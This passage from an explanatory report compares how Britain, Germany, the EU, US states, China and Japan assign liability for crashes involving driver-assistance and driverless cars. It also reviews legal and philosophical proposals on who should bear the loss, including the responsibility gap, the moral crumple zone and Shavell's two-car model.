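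A few states go further. Tennessee law also treats the system as the driver when a court decides whether the vehicle's owner is civilly liable, as long as the system was used reasonably and according to the maker's instructions. Michigan requires a carmaker that runs its own on-demand automated fleet to assume liability for incidents in which the system was at fault.

These laws do not affect the first crash, because a Level 2 system is not an automated driving system. In the second crash, Florida law would treat the system as the operator for traffic offenses, but the van driver could still sue the commuter for ignoring the request and the maker for a defect. In the third crash, the van driver would sue the company that runs the robotaxi. A Florida bill to limit makers' liability failed.

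In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo car after what they described as an illegal U-turn, but had nobody to ticket. California's Assembly Bill 1777, which took effect in July 2026, allows an officer to send the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which the company must pass on to the state's DMV. Companies must also give emergency services a way to reach a human, and move their cars out of an area when officials ask.

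A notice carries no fine. Its effect depends on whether the DMV uses it when deciding whether to restrict or suspend a company's permit. The DMV suspended Cruise's permit after the San Francisco crash. Notices could also matter in civil cases. One notice for passing a stopped school bus proves little about a later crash, but 20 would make it hard for the company to deny that it knew of the problem.

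### Bills in the U.S. Congress

Federal law has traditionally regulated vehicles and state law drivers. A car that drives itself falls under both. The Trump administration is developing federal requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Congress is considering its own approach.

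The main bill, the US Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), covers only Levels 3 to 5. It would require makers to prepare a safety case showing that the system does not present an unreasonable risk. Among other things, they would have to explain how a Level 3 car gives its user enough time to take over, how a Level 4 car stops safely, and how either responds to school buses. A car with no manual controls would need to give passengers a way to make it stop.

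Britain's government will assess a vehicle before authorizing it, whereas under this bill the maker would write its own safety case and show it to NHTSA on request. The safety case could still be useful in court. If it did not mention vehicles stopped partly in a lane, the van driver's lawyers would question the maker about the omission.

The bill would stop states from banning the sale of systems that have a safety case, and from requiring their own reports on serious crashes. Makers could still be sued, because compliance would not exempt anyone from liability at common law, the judge-made law on which most injury claims rest. Companies would also have to report their automated mileage every quarter for about five years, which would fill a gap in the crash statistics.

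A House subcommittee voted 12 to 11 in February 2026 to send the bill to the full committee, according to The Lobby News' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). The bill's deadline for setting up a national crash database, September 30, 2026, has passed. If the bill has not become law when the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

A shorter bill from August, the US Congress' *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026* (2026), could do much more to change who pays. It would abolish common-law liability for failing to build or equip a vehicle beyond what federal safety standards require. No federal standard requires driver-monitoring cameras or restricts Level 2 systems to suitable roads, so under this bill Tesla would have argued that two of the main design claims in *Benavides* could not go to a jury. The plaintiffs might have answered that a maker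 cannot exceed a standard that does not exist. The bill would have threatened their claim that Tesla failed to warn drivers less, since it is about how companies build and equip cars.

### China and Japan

In China, the driver is responsible in the first crash, as the Supreme People's Court confirmed in the case of the drunk man who slept in the passenger seat. Under the Road Traffic Safety Law, compulsory insurance pays first. The law divides the remaining loss by fault when two motor vehicles collide, but is stricter on the vehicle's side when the victim is a pedestrian or cyclist.

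Rules from 2023 require the company that operates a Level 3 or Level 4 car in the national pilot program to pay the vehicle's share of the compensation. That company can then recover money from a maker, software developer or safety operator who was at fault. Britain has a similar rule, but there the insurer pays first.

Shenzhen's 2022 regulation requires the driver to pay compensation, or the owner or manager if the car is fully automated and nobody is driving. Whoever pays can then claim against the maker or seller if a defect caused the accident. A Level 3 user in Shenzhen may therefore have to pay first for the car's error and pursue the maker afterward, which is the opposite of what British law is meant to achieve.

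Japan relies on a law from 1955. Whoever operates a vehicle for their own benefit, usually the owner, must compensate an injured person unless they can prove that they and the driver were careful, that the victim or a third party was at fault, and that the vehicle had no defect or malfunction. An owner cannot avoid liability by blaming the software, and the injured person does not have to show what went wrong with it.

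Since 2020, Japan has allowed drivers using a Level 3 system to look at a phone or screen, provided they can take over immediately when the system reaches its limits. Since 2023, it has required Level 4 services to have a permit and a designated supervisor in the vehicle or at a remote center. After a crash, the supervisor must call the emergency services and send someone to the scene. A duty like this would have helped the woman under the Cruise car in San Francisco more than a rule about who pays.

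### The three crashes compared

The British row shows the law as it stands if the government has authorized the vehicle and brought the whole of the 2024 Act into force. The rules in the European row apply in addition to each member state's traffic law, including Germany's.

| | Level 2, driver on a phone | Level 3, takeover request ignored | Empty robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Driver is liable and their insurer pays; driver can be prosecuted | Insurer pays, then can claim against the maker; user can be prosecuted unless the car failed to cope safely | Insurer pays, then can claim against the maker; company answers to the regulator |
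| Germany | Keeper and driver | Keeper, and driver for breaking the duty to take over | Keeper, and technical supervisor if negligent |
| EU product liability | Maker, if the car was defective, for the whole loss | Same | Same, including the software developer |
| Florida | Driver, and maker for its percentage of the fault | System is the operator under traffic law; driver and maker can both be sued | Company, for negligence or a defect |
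| China | Driver | Operating company in the national pilot; driver under Shenzhen's rules | Operating company, or the owner or manager in Shenzhen |
| Japan | Owner, and driver if careless | Owner, and driver if careless | Company running the service |

The van driver's position changes least in Germany and Japan, where the same party is liable at every level of automation. It changes most in Florida. After the first crash, the van driver has a simple negligence claim against the other driver, who may have little insurance. After the third, the van driver may need proof about the software, but the claim is against a company that can afford to pay.

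### Names and advertising

If a person's legal duties depend on whether they must watch the road, they need to know which kind of car they are in. From January 7, 2027, businesses marketing to British consumers may use eight terms only for vehicles that the government has listed or authorized as self-driving, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). The terms are "automated", "automated driving", "autonomous", "autonomous driving", "drive autonomously", "drive itself", "driverless" and "self-driving".

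Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026) explains that "automated" and "autonomous" are prohibited only as descriptions of a vehicle's overall capabilities. A seller can therefore still advertise "autonomous emergency braking". A company that sold a Level 2 system as "Full Self-Driving" would break the rule, and adding "Supervised" in brackets would not obviously help, since the offense is using the term. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, and managers can also be guilty if they consented to the offense or caused it by neglect.

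"Autopilot" is not on the list, so a prosecutor would have to rely on the 2024 Act's second marketing offense, which covers any commercial communication likely to confuse road users about whether an unauthorized vehicle can safely drive itself. For this offense, courts must assume that an unauthorized vehicle cannot safely drive itself, so a company could not defend its advertising by proving that its car was safe enough to do so.

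In 2022 the California DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". An administrative judge agreed after a hearing in 2025 and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in the state. In December 2025 the DMV adopted the finding but gave Tesla time to correct its marketing. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, and in February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend the licenses. Tesla has gone to court to overturn the finding that its advertising was false.

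Since 2023, a separate California law has prohibited makers and dealers from naming or describing a Level 2 feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the car is autonomous. China's industry ministry told carmakers in April 2025 not to exaggerate what their driver assistance could do, shortly after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi sedan.

Such laws let a regulator act against an advertisement without finding someone who relied on it. The injured bystanders in *Benavides* could not sue over advertising because they had not relied on it. A regulator can fine a company or suspend its license in such a case, but neither penalty compensates anyone.

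### Supervised cars that drive door to door

All these statutes separate driver assistance from automated driving by whether a human must watch the road, not by how much of the driving the car does. Some Level 2 systems now handle whole trips, including city junctions and parking. Their drivers have the same legal duties as someone using basic lane-keeping on a highway, even though the experiments on supervision suggest that a very reliable system is harder to supervise.

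For example, Uber and Wayve, a British developer of driving software, launched London's first commercial robotaxi service on September 3, 2026. According to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026), TfL licensed the cars as private hire vehicles instead of using the new permits. A licensed driver must therefore sit behind the wheel, ready to intervene, and stays legally responsible for the whole journey, even while the software drives. At launch, no operator in London had completed the first stage of the permit process.

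If one of these cars hit a cyclist, the law would treat the crash like the first one, although the passenger might think of it as the third. The driver could be prosecuted for the car's mistake, without the immunity that a user-in-charge will have. Wayve and Uber could still face civil claims, but the driver would be the obvious person to blame. If the same car later ran the same route under a permit, with nobody in the driver's seat, responsibility would pass to the companies.

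This gives makers a reason to keep calling a system Level 2 even when it could do more. The SELF DRIVE Act would require the maker of a Level 3 car to have a safety case and report mileage, but would require neither for a Level 2 car that drives just as well. The bill takes its definitions from J3016, which bases the level on the maker's intention, so a company could largely choose whether the new duties applied to it.

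The bill would also create a gap in crash reporting. For any vehicle equipped with an automated driving system, it would replace NHTSA's existing reporting order with a requirement to report crashes in which that system was engaged. Many cars will have both automated driving and driver assistance, such as a Level 3 system for some freeways and Level 2 assistance for other roads. Read literally, the bill would require no report if such a car crashed while using only its Level 2 feature, even if someone died. The drafters probably did not intend this, and a one-line amendment could correct it.

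### Handovers seconds before a crash

Statutes that name the system as the operator "when engaged", as Florida's does, leave room for dispute when the system switches off just before a crash. A Level 3 car travelling at 100 km/h might drift toward a truck and switch off its automated system half a second, or 14 meters, before impact. Read literally, the statute would make the person in the driver's seat the operator at the time of the collision. This matters less in a civil claim, as the Key Largo verdict showed, because the court can consider what the system did earlier. A traffic charge is more likely to depend on who was driving at the moment of impact.

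The SELF DRIVE Act would keep the 30-second window from NHTSA's reporting order. The window works for collecting data, but it would be unfair as a liability rule, because a person who ran a red light 25 seconds after taking over could blame the software.

Under Britain's 2024 Act, whether the immunity continues after the handover depends on what caused the offense, not on how much time has passed. The immunity continues if the offense results from something the car did while the person was the user-in-charge. It does not apply if the offense also results from the person then driving worse than a careful and competent driver would have "in the circumstances". Someone who takes the wheel half a second before reaching a truck and cannot steer clear would be immune, but someone who had eight seconds and spent them finishing a text message would probably not be.

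Most real handovers will fall between these cases. A court would have to decide what a careful driver can do in the three seconds after looking up from a book, and the takeover experiments would become evidence on that point. It would also need a log showing exactly when control passed from the car to the driver. Germany already requires cars to record this. In Britain the Act lets the government require it, but the detailed rules are not yet in force.

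## Arguments about who should bear the loss

Laws that treat driver assistance and automated driving differently reflect a view about who should pay when a car drives badly. Philosophers have asked whether anyone deserves blame for such a crash, while lawyers and economists have mostly asked which rule would compensate the injured and prevent future crashes. The answers can differ because a company may owe money for harm that was nobody's fault.

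### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that learning machines will cause harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible. It assumes that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives. The user of an ordinary machine can meet this condition because the manual describes what the machine will do. The user is then responsible for the results of normal operation, and the maker is responsible for anything outside the specification. For example, we blame the person who lit a candle if it burns a house down, but we blame the maker if it explodes.

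Matthias argues that makers and users both lose control of machines that learn. The maker of a neural network cannot read what the network has learned and can only test it with examples. If the machine keeps learning in use, its behavior also depends on surroundings the maker never saw, and it has to make mistakes to learn. The user cannot supervise a machine that works too fast to follow or has better information than the user does. Matthias adds that society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work. Society must therefore find a way to deal with harm that nobody controlled, or it will blame people unjustly.

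In one example, a robot dog teaches itself to gallop because galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a child. The maker did not program the gallop, and the parents only switched the dog on.

The argument applies less well to cars. Driving companies generally train their software before release and install the same version across a fleet, so a car does not keep learning as it drives. When Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses more often, its engineers traced the change to one release. Matthias is right that nobody can list in advance every error a trained network will make, but a company can estimate how often its cars will hit something and decide whether that is too often. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they cannot rule out a particular error. But doctors cannot rule out particular errors either, and we still blame a doctor who takes an unreasonable risk.

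Matthias also discusses moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. For example, an employer generally pays for an employee's careless driving at work even if the employer did nothing blameworthy.

In a 2015 paper on crashes of autonomous vehicles, the philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin proposed that users pay for the harm as a group, through a tax or compulsory insurance, regardless of who is to blame. They reasoned that everyone who uses such a car exposes others to a risk, and that luck determines whose car hits someone. They worried that making carmakers pay for all the harm could keep life-saving cars off the market. They also thought it unfair to blame the user of a fully automated car for failing to intervene, since people cannot stay alert enough to do so.

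A flat tax would compensate victims but do little for safety, because the maker of the most dangerous car would pay the same tax even if it improved the car. Insurance premiums that varied by model would work better.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that an automated car has a limited kind of agency, which it exercises in collaboration with people who set its goals, supervise it and can change or stop it. In his account, those people are responsible for what the car does, much as a manager is responsible for what a subordinate does. The person in the driver's seat supervises a car with driver assistance, while the supervisor of a driverless car is more plausibly the company that monitors it and updates its software.

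Nyholm's reply gives a reason to treat the two kinds of car differently only if the supervisor has real power over the car, and a driver who gets half a second's warning does not.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, try to close the gap with evidence about how the machine works. They would treat a system's goals as a stand-in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for care, and trace each to the people who shaped it. In the Cruise crash, a court using this approach could ask who was responsible for software that did not account for the risk that the Nissan would hit the pedestrian, and what those people knew.

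### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish has almost the opposite worry from Matthias, which is that people do find someone to blame but often choose the person nearest to the machine. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

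Elish drew on accidents such as the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the startled pilots stalled the plane. Automation contributed to the crash, even though the pilots are easy to blame. They had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude because the autopilot usually did it, and they had to take over when the plane was especially hard to fly.

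The description fits best when someone has formal responsibility but little practical control, such as a driver who regains control half a second before impact. It only partly fits Rafaela Vasquez, the operator of Uber's test car, who had time to act but was looking away.

Elish's idea describes a common unfairness but does not determine how much the human should pay. It also depends on a claim about how people assign blame, and the evidence from the experiments described earlier is mixed.

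### One driverless crash under five proposals

To compare the main legal proposals, suppose an empty robotaxi comes upon the van with the flat tire. The van's driver is crouching in the road beside the wheel and has left the hazard lights off. The robotaxi steers around the van but hits the driver because its software does not recognize a crouching person. No part has broken, and every car in the fleet runs the same software. The van driver has $700,000 in medical bills and lost earnings, and a jury would value the pain at another $300,000. A court that divided the fault would assign the van driver 10 percent.

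Under ordinary product liability, the van driver has to show that the design was defective, which in many states means identifying a reasonable alternative design. The van driver's expert might say that the company should have trained the network on more images of people crouching. The company's expert might reply that this would have made the car brake for trash bags. If the jury believes the van driver's expert, the van driver recovers $900,000. Otherwise the van driver gets nothing and may have spent several hundred thousand dollars on the case.

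Geistfeld (2017), in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles*, would keep product liability but make it more predictable. As Abraham and Rabin (2018) explain in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, he would protect a maker from design claims if testing before sale showed its vehicle to be at least twice as safe as conventional ones and the maker warned buyers of the remaining risks. The maker could still be liable for breaking federal safety rules, or for giving bystanders less weight than customers when designing the car. If the robotaxi had passed its tests, the van driver would probably lose.

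Abraham and Rabin think this standard is too easy to meet. Waymo reports a rate of crashes with any reported injury 82 percent below the human benchmark, which would make its cars more than five times as safe. Abraham and Rabin also object that product liability has never compared a design with the one it made obsolete. A chainsaw's trigger guard can be defective even if the saw is twice as safe as one with no guard. Geistfeld intended the comparison only for a transitional period, when conventional cars are still the realistic alternative.

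**Common enterprise liability.** David Vladeck, a law professor, argued in 2014 that product liability is adequate when someone can trace a crash to a human decision, but that crashes nobody can explain require strict liability. He would make the carmaker and its suppliers jointly liable, so the van driver could collect the full award from any of them without proving whose part or code had failed. Abraham and Rabin consider joint liability unnecessary because a carmaker can estimate these risks beforehand and allocate them by contract with its suppliers.

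**Computer-driver negligence.** Widen and Koopman have proposed judging the software as if it were a human driver. If a careful human would have avoided the crash, the software would count as negligent and the company behind it would pay. A careful driver would slow down for a van stopped half in the lane at dusk, and would expect someone to be near it. The van driver would need video and perhaps a reconstruction to prove negligence, but not the source code, and would probably recover $900,000 at much lower cost. Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist, brought a similar claim against General Motors in 2018, but the case settled.

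Thirty years without a crash is no defense for a human driver who runs a red light. The same reasoning answers a company that objects to being liable for one mistake when its fleet drives better than people do. A better objection is that the human standard is sometimes too low. On a dark night, the robotaxi's laser sensors could have detected the van driver when a careful human might not have. The van driver would then have to bring a product liability claim, which Widen and Koopman's proposal would still allow.

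**Manufacturer enterprise responsibility.** Abraham and Rabin would replace lawsuits over injuries from Level 4 and 5 vehicles with a national fund that manufacturers pay for. Their model is workers' compensation, under which employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault and workers give up the right to sue. The van driver would have to show only that the injury arose out of the vehicle's operation. The fund would pay the $700,000, up to the scheme's limits, plus a scheduled amount for substantial pain.

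The fund would not cover injuries caused by an owner's negligence, such as skipping a software update, but the fund would have to prove the negligence. If a fleet company had maintained the robotaxi badly, the van driver could probably still sue that company. A pedestrian who stepped directly in front of a car might get nothing, because the injury would not count as arising from the car's operation.

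The main argument for the scheme is that makers can do the most to prevent crashes. If they pay for every injury, they can weigh that cost against the cost of a safer design, and they have a reason to research crashes that nobody yet knows how to avoid. For example, a car might crash because another company's car failed to send it a warning signal. If the maker of the crashed car has to pay for its passengers' injuries, it has a reason to develop a car that does not depend on the signal.

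The scheme would start only when a quarter of all registered vehicles were Level 4 or 5. Americans have more than 250 million registered vehicles, and Waymo is working toward 20,000 robotaxis, which would be fewer than one in 10,000 of that total. *Commuting to Mars*, a published response, considers the scheme sensible for how people use cars today but warns that it could stop working if that changes. For instance, if a few fleet companies carried most passengers, their choices of routes and remote staff could matter as much as the manufacturer's design.

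The fifth proposal, strict liability to the state, would make the company pay $1 million to the government and nothing to the van driver.

### Shavell's two-car problem

Shavell's *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) argues that when two driverless cars collide, making each side compensate the other does almost nothing to improve safety.

| Rule | Own loss | Paid out | Received | Final cost to each side |
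|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $100,000 | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Each pays the other | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Each pays the state | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $200,000 |

If the two sides pay each other, the payments cancel out and each bears a cost of $100,000, the same as if there were no liability, although the crash did $200,000 of harm. If they pay the state instead, each bears the full $200,000.

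The share of the loss that owners bear affects which cars they buy. Suppose a collision causes $200,000 of harm, and better sensors cost $3,000 per car and prevent one collision for every 50 cars that have them. The sensors save society $200,000 divided by 50, or $4,000 per car, so they are worth fitting. Owners will buy them if they bear the full $200,000 per collision, but not if they bear only $100,000, because the sensors would then save them only $2,000 per car.

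Who bears the loss also affects how much people travel. If an extra 1,000 miles adds a 1 in 2,000 chance of a collision, it costs society $100 on average. An owner who values those trips at $70 will still make them if they cost the owner $50, but not if they cost the owner $100.

Moving liability to the makers does not help in Shavell's model. Each maker pays for the harm to the other car and recovers the money from its own customers through a charge per mile. Those customers receive compensation for their own losses, so a collision again costs each side $100,000. A negligence rule could make cars safe enough if courts knew the right standard, but people would still travel too much. Making the makers pay the state would solve the problems of both unsafe cars and excessive travel.

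The two sides would together bear $400,000 for a crash that did $200,000 of harm. Shavell replies that this would not make them too cautious, because they are strangers who decide separately. This reasoning does not hold if both cars belong to one fleet. The company already bears the whole $200,000, and having to pay another $200,000 would make it spend too much on safety. Robotaxi fleets would therefore need an exception.

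Both sides would also have a reason to hide the crash, since together they would save $200,000 by not reporting it. Shavell expects electronic records to reveal such crashes and would require companies to report them. Given Cruise's incomplete reports, a regulator might prefer to get the data directly from the cars.

Shavell's conclusion also depends on buyers knowing how safe each car is. Informed buyers will demand safe cars even without liability, because they bear their own losses, which is why strict liability adds so little in the model. But today's drivers probably underestimate their risks and know little about the law, according to an article on automaker liability from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. If buyers of driverless cars are equally ill-informed, making the manufacturer pay could improve safety a good deal.

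The proposal is less useful when a robotaxi hits the van driver on foot. Only the van driver is badly hurt, so ordinary strict liability already makes the company bear the whole loss. Shavell accepts that existing forms of strict liability may work tolerably well when one side causes the harm and the other suffers it. If the company paid the state instead, the van driver would have to rely on personal health and disability insurance, which Shavell considers a cheaper way to compensate people than lawsuits. A van driver without insurance would get nothing. If the rule also applied to people on foot, as Shavell says it could in principle, the van driver might owe the state for the dent in the robotaxi.

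| Rule | What the van driver must prove | What the van driver receives | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary product liability | A defect, often with a safer alternative | $900,000 or nothing | The maker |
| Geistfeld's version | Poor test results or warnings, neglect of bystanders, or a broken safety rule | $900,000 or nothing | The maker |
| Common enterprise liability | That the vehicle caused the injury | Up to $1 million | Any company that built the vehicle or its parts |
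| Computer-driver negligence | That a careful human would have avoided the crash | $900,000 or nothing | The company behind the software |
| Manufacturer enterprise responsibility | That the injury arose from the vehicle's operation | Up to $700,000, plus a scheduled amount for pain | A fund that makers finance |
| Strict liability to the state | Nothing | Nothing from the company | The company pays the state |

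### The case for treating the two kinds of car differently

Economists often recommend placing a loss on the "least-cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it most cheaply. For a driverless car, this is nearly always a company. A robotaxi passenger has no part in the driving, while the company chooses the software, the routes, the maintenance and whether to run the fleet in fog. In a Level 2 car, which only assists the driver, it will often be the driver, who can look up and brake.

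Robotaxis and Level 2 systems also differ in what the company promised. A robotaxi company tells passengers that they need not watch the road, and it would be unfair to make them bear the loss for believing it. A Level 2 driver has agreed to watch, and other people on the road rely on that. But companies' promises are not always consistent. *Litigating Partial Autonomy* (Robertson, 2024) quotes a 2016 Tesla video: "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." A promise to the buyer also does not settle what the company or the buyer owes a bystander, who never agreed to anything.

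A robotaxi company holds nearly all the evidence about a crash, and there may be nobody in the car who can testify, so it seems fair to make the company explain what happened or pay. This is a good reason to change the burden of proof, but it largely applies to driver assistance too. Makers of driver assistance also hold most of the data about their systems, and in San Antonio only Ford could decrypt the records from the driver-camera module. A rule that presumes a defect when a company withholds its logs makes sense at every level of automation.

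Abraham and Rabin leave Level 3 out of their compensation fund because a Level 3 crash may come from the automation, a bad takeover by the driver or both, and they think working out which would cost more than it was worth. They therefore draw the line between Levels 3 and 4, whereas Britain's statutes draw it between Levels 2 and 3. The best place for the line depends on its purpose. Level 3 users who are allowed to read a book deserve protection from prosecution for the car's mistakes, but a compensation fund that pays regardless of fault works best when there is no driver at all.

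### The case against a sharp line

Carmakers often say that the driver of a Level 2 car is fully responsible because the system requires constant supervision. Robertson thinks they are probably wrong about the law. Product liability and comparative fault already allow a jury to divide responsibility, as the *Benavides* jury did a year after Robertson's article appeared.

Robertson also thinks the carmakers' position is unfair, because the driver and the software share the work. Together they should drive very well, since software never gets bored or drunk and people are better at handling surprises, but the automation leads drivers to rely on it too much and slows their reactions when it fails. Makers add to the problem by overstating what their systems can do, which critics call "autonowashing". Robertson argues that a company that designs this division of work and profits from drivers'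 trust should share the cost when it fails, and wants courts to judge the driver and the car as one system.

The least-cost avoider principle can also support this view. A driver can easily look up once, but staying alert through 500 uneventful hours is very hard, and the supervision experiments suggest that many people will fail. A $40 camera that detects a distracted driver may be the cheaper way to prevent the crash.

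Robertson describes a crash on San Francisco's Bay Bridge on Thanksgiving Day 2022. A Tesla suddenly moved into the far left lane and stopped, causing an eight-car pile-up that injured nine people, one of them two years old. The driver said that Full Self-Driving was on and had malfunctioned. If that is true, even an attentive driver would have had very little time to notice that the car was stopping for no reason and press the accelerator, so it would be wrong to apply a rule that always holds the Level 2 driver responsible.

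In his article for the Cato Institute, the law professor Kyle Logue proposes that every carmaker pay the economic losses from any crash involving one of its new cars, whether a person, a computer or both were driving. Nobody would have to establish who was in control half a second before impact, and a company could not reduce its liability by calling a system Level 2. Makers would add the expected cost to the price of the car, so driverless cars would become relatively cheaper if they crash less.

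The scheme would make sober drivers pay, through the price of their cars, for part of the harm drunk drivers cause. Logue hopes that carmakers would work with insurers, who can now track speeding and hard braking, to charge careless drivers more. The scheme would also raise the price of new cars but not old ones, so some people might keep older, less safe cars for longer.

### Innovation and reckless users

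Companies reply that heavy liability delays a technology that saves lives. *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (Marchant and Bazzi, 2020) calls manufacturers' concern about liability one of the greatest obstacles to faster deployment and concludes that the concern is justified. If driverless cars prevent injuries, more people will be injured during a delay, and they will never know that a different liability rule would have protected them.

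Abraham and Rabin expect liability to have little effect, because the potential profits are so large and payments into a fund would be more predictable than jury verdicts. Recent experience partly supports this view. Waymo has expanded to several American cities without any special protection from lawsuits. Cruise closed after a single notorious crash, but losing its permits and misleading the authorities did it more damage than the compensation it paid. Neither case shows what smaller companies would have done under a different rule, and some may never have entered the market.

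The American Association for Justice's *Driven to Safety 2017* (2017) argues that strict liability would encourage makers to build the safest possible vehicles and might suit a future without human drivers. The association represents trial lawyers, who benefit from rules that make injury claims easier to win and would lose work if a compensation fund replaced lawsuits.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) opposes special rules for new technology in general. Dickinson argues that the ordinary law of negligence, contracts and crime can adapt to new inventions, while statutes written for a particular technology discourage experiments and protect established companies. Under this approach, driverless cars would have no separate rules, whether stricter or more lenient. But ordinary law adapts through published decisions, and carmakers have settled many of the cases that could have produced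 them.

Industry's other reply is that makers and their careful customers should not have to pay for reckless users who defeat the safeguards. This is convincing for the drunk man in China who tricked the monitoring and fell asleep, but much less so for a driver who looked away for four seconds while the car's camera classified them as attentive. A fair rule could put most of the loss on the driver in the first case and a much larger share on the maker in the second.

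The reckless driver may still be unable to pay, like the underinsured commuter in the earlier example. Someone else then has to bear the shortfall, and neither the van driver nor the maker was reckless. The maker can spread the loss over thousands of cars and had some influence over how people used them, but it may already have done everything reasonable to prevent the misuse.

### Which disagreements are about facts

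Some of these disputes are about facts that researchers could investigate, such as how many drivers still supervise a reliable system properly after a year of using it, whether buyers know which cars are safer, and how much of each dollar a fund or a court would spend on administration. The evidence that people supervise automation poorly is fairly good, although much of it comes from simulators. There is less evidence that liability slows deployment, and most of it comes from companies with an interest in the answer.

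Other premises are moral. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's proposal depends on the premise that people who expose others to a risk should share its costs, even if they drove no worse than anyone else. The case for charging Level 2 drivers depends on the premise that people who agree to do a job are responsible for it, even if most people do it badly. According to the argument about innovation, today's victims should receive less compensation so that there will be fewer victims later. Knowing exactly how many people this would save does not show that it is fair.

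Several arguments combine empirical and moral claims. Matthias makes the empirical claim that nobody can foresee what a learning machine will do and the moral claim that blame requires control. Shavell's arithmetic is correct given his model's assumptions, some of which are testable. But he measures success by the benefits of travel minus the costs of safety and accidents, with no separate weight for compensating the injured. Suppose a trial showed that paying damages to the state reduced crashes by 10 percent but left some uninsured victims with nothing. People who think liability exists mainly to prevent harm would probably adopt the rule, while those who think the company owes something to the person it hit would probably reject it.
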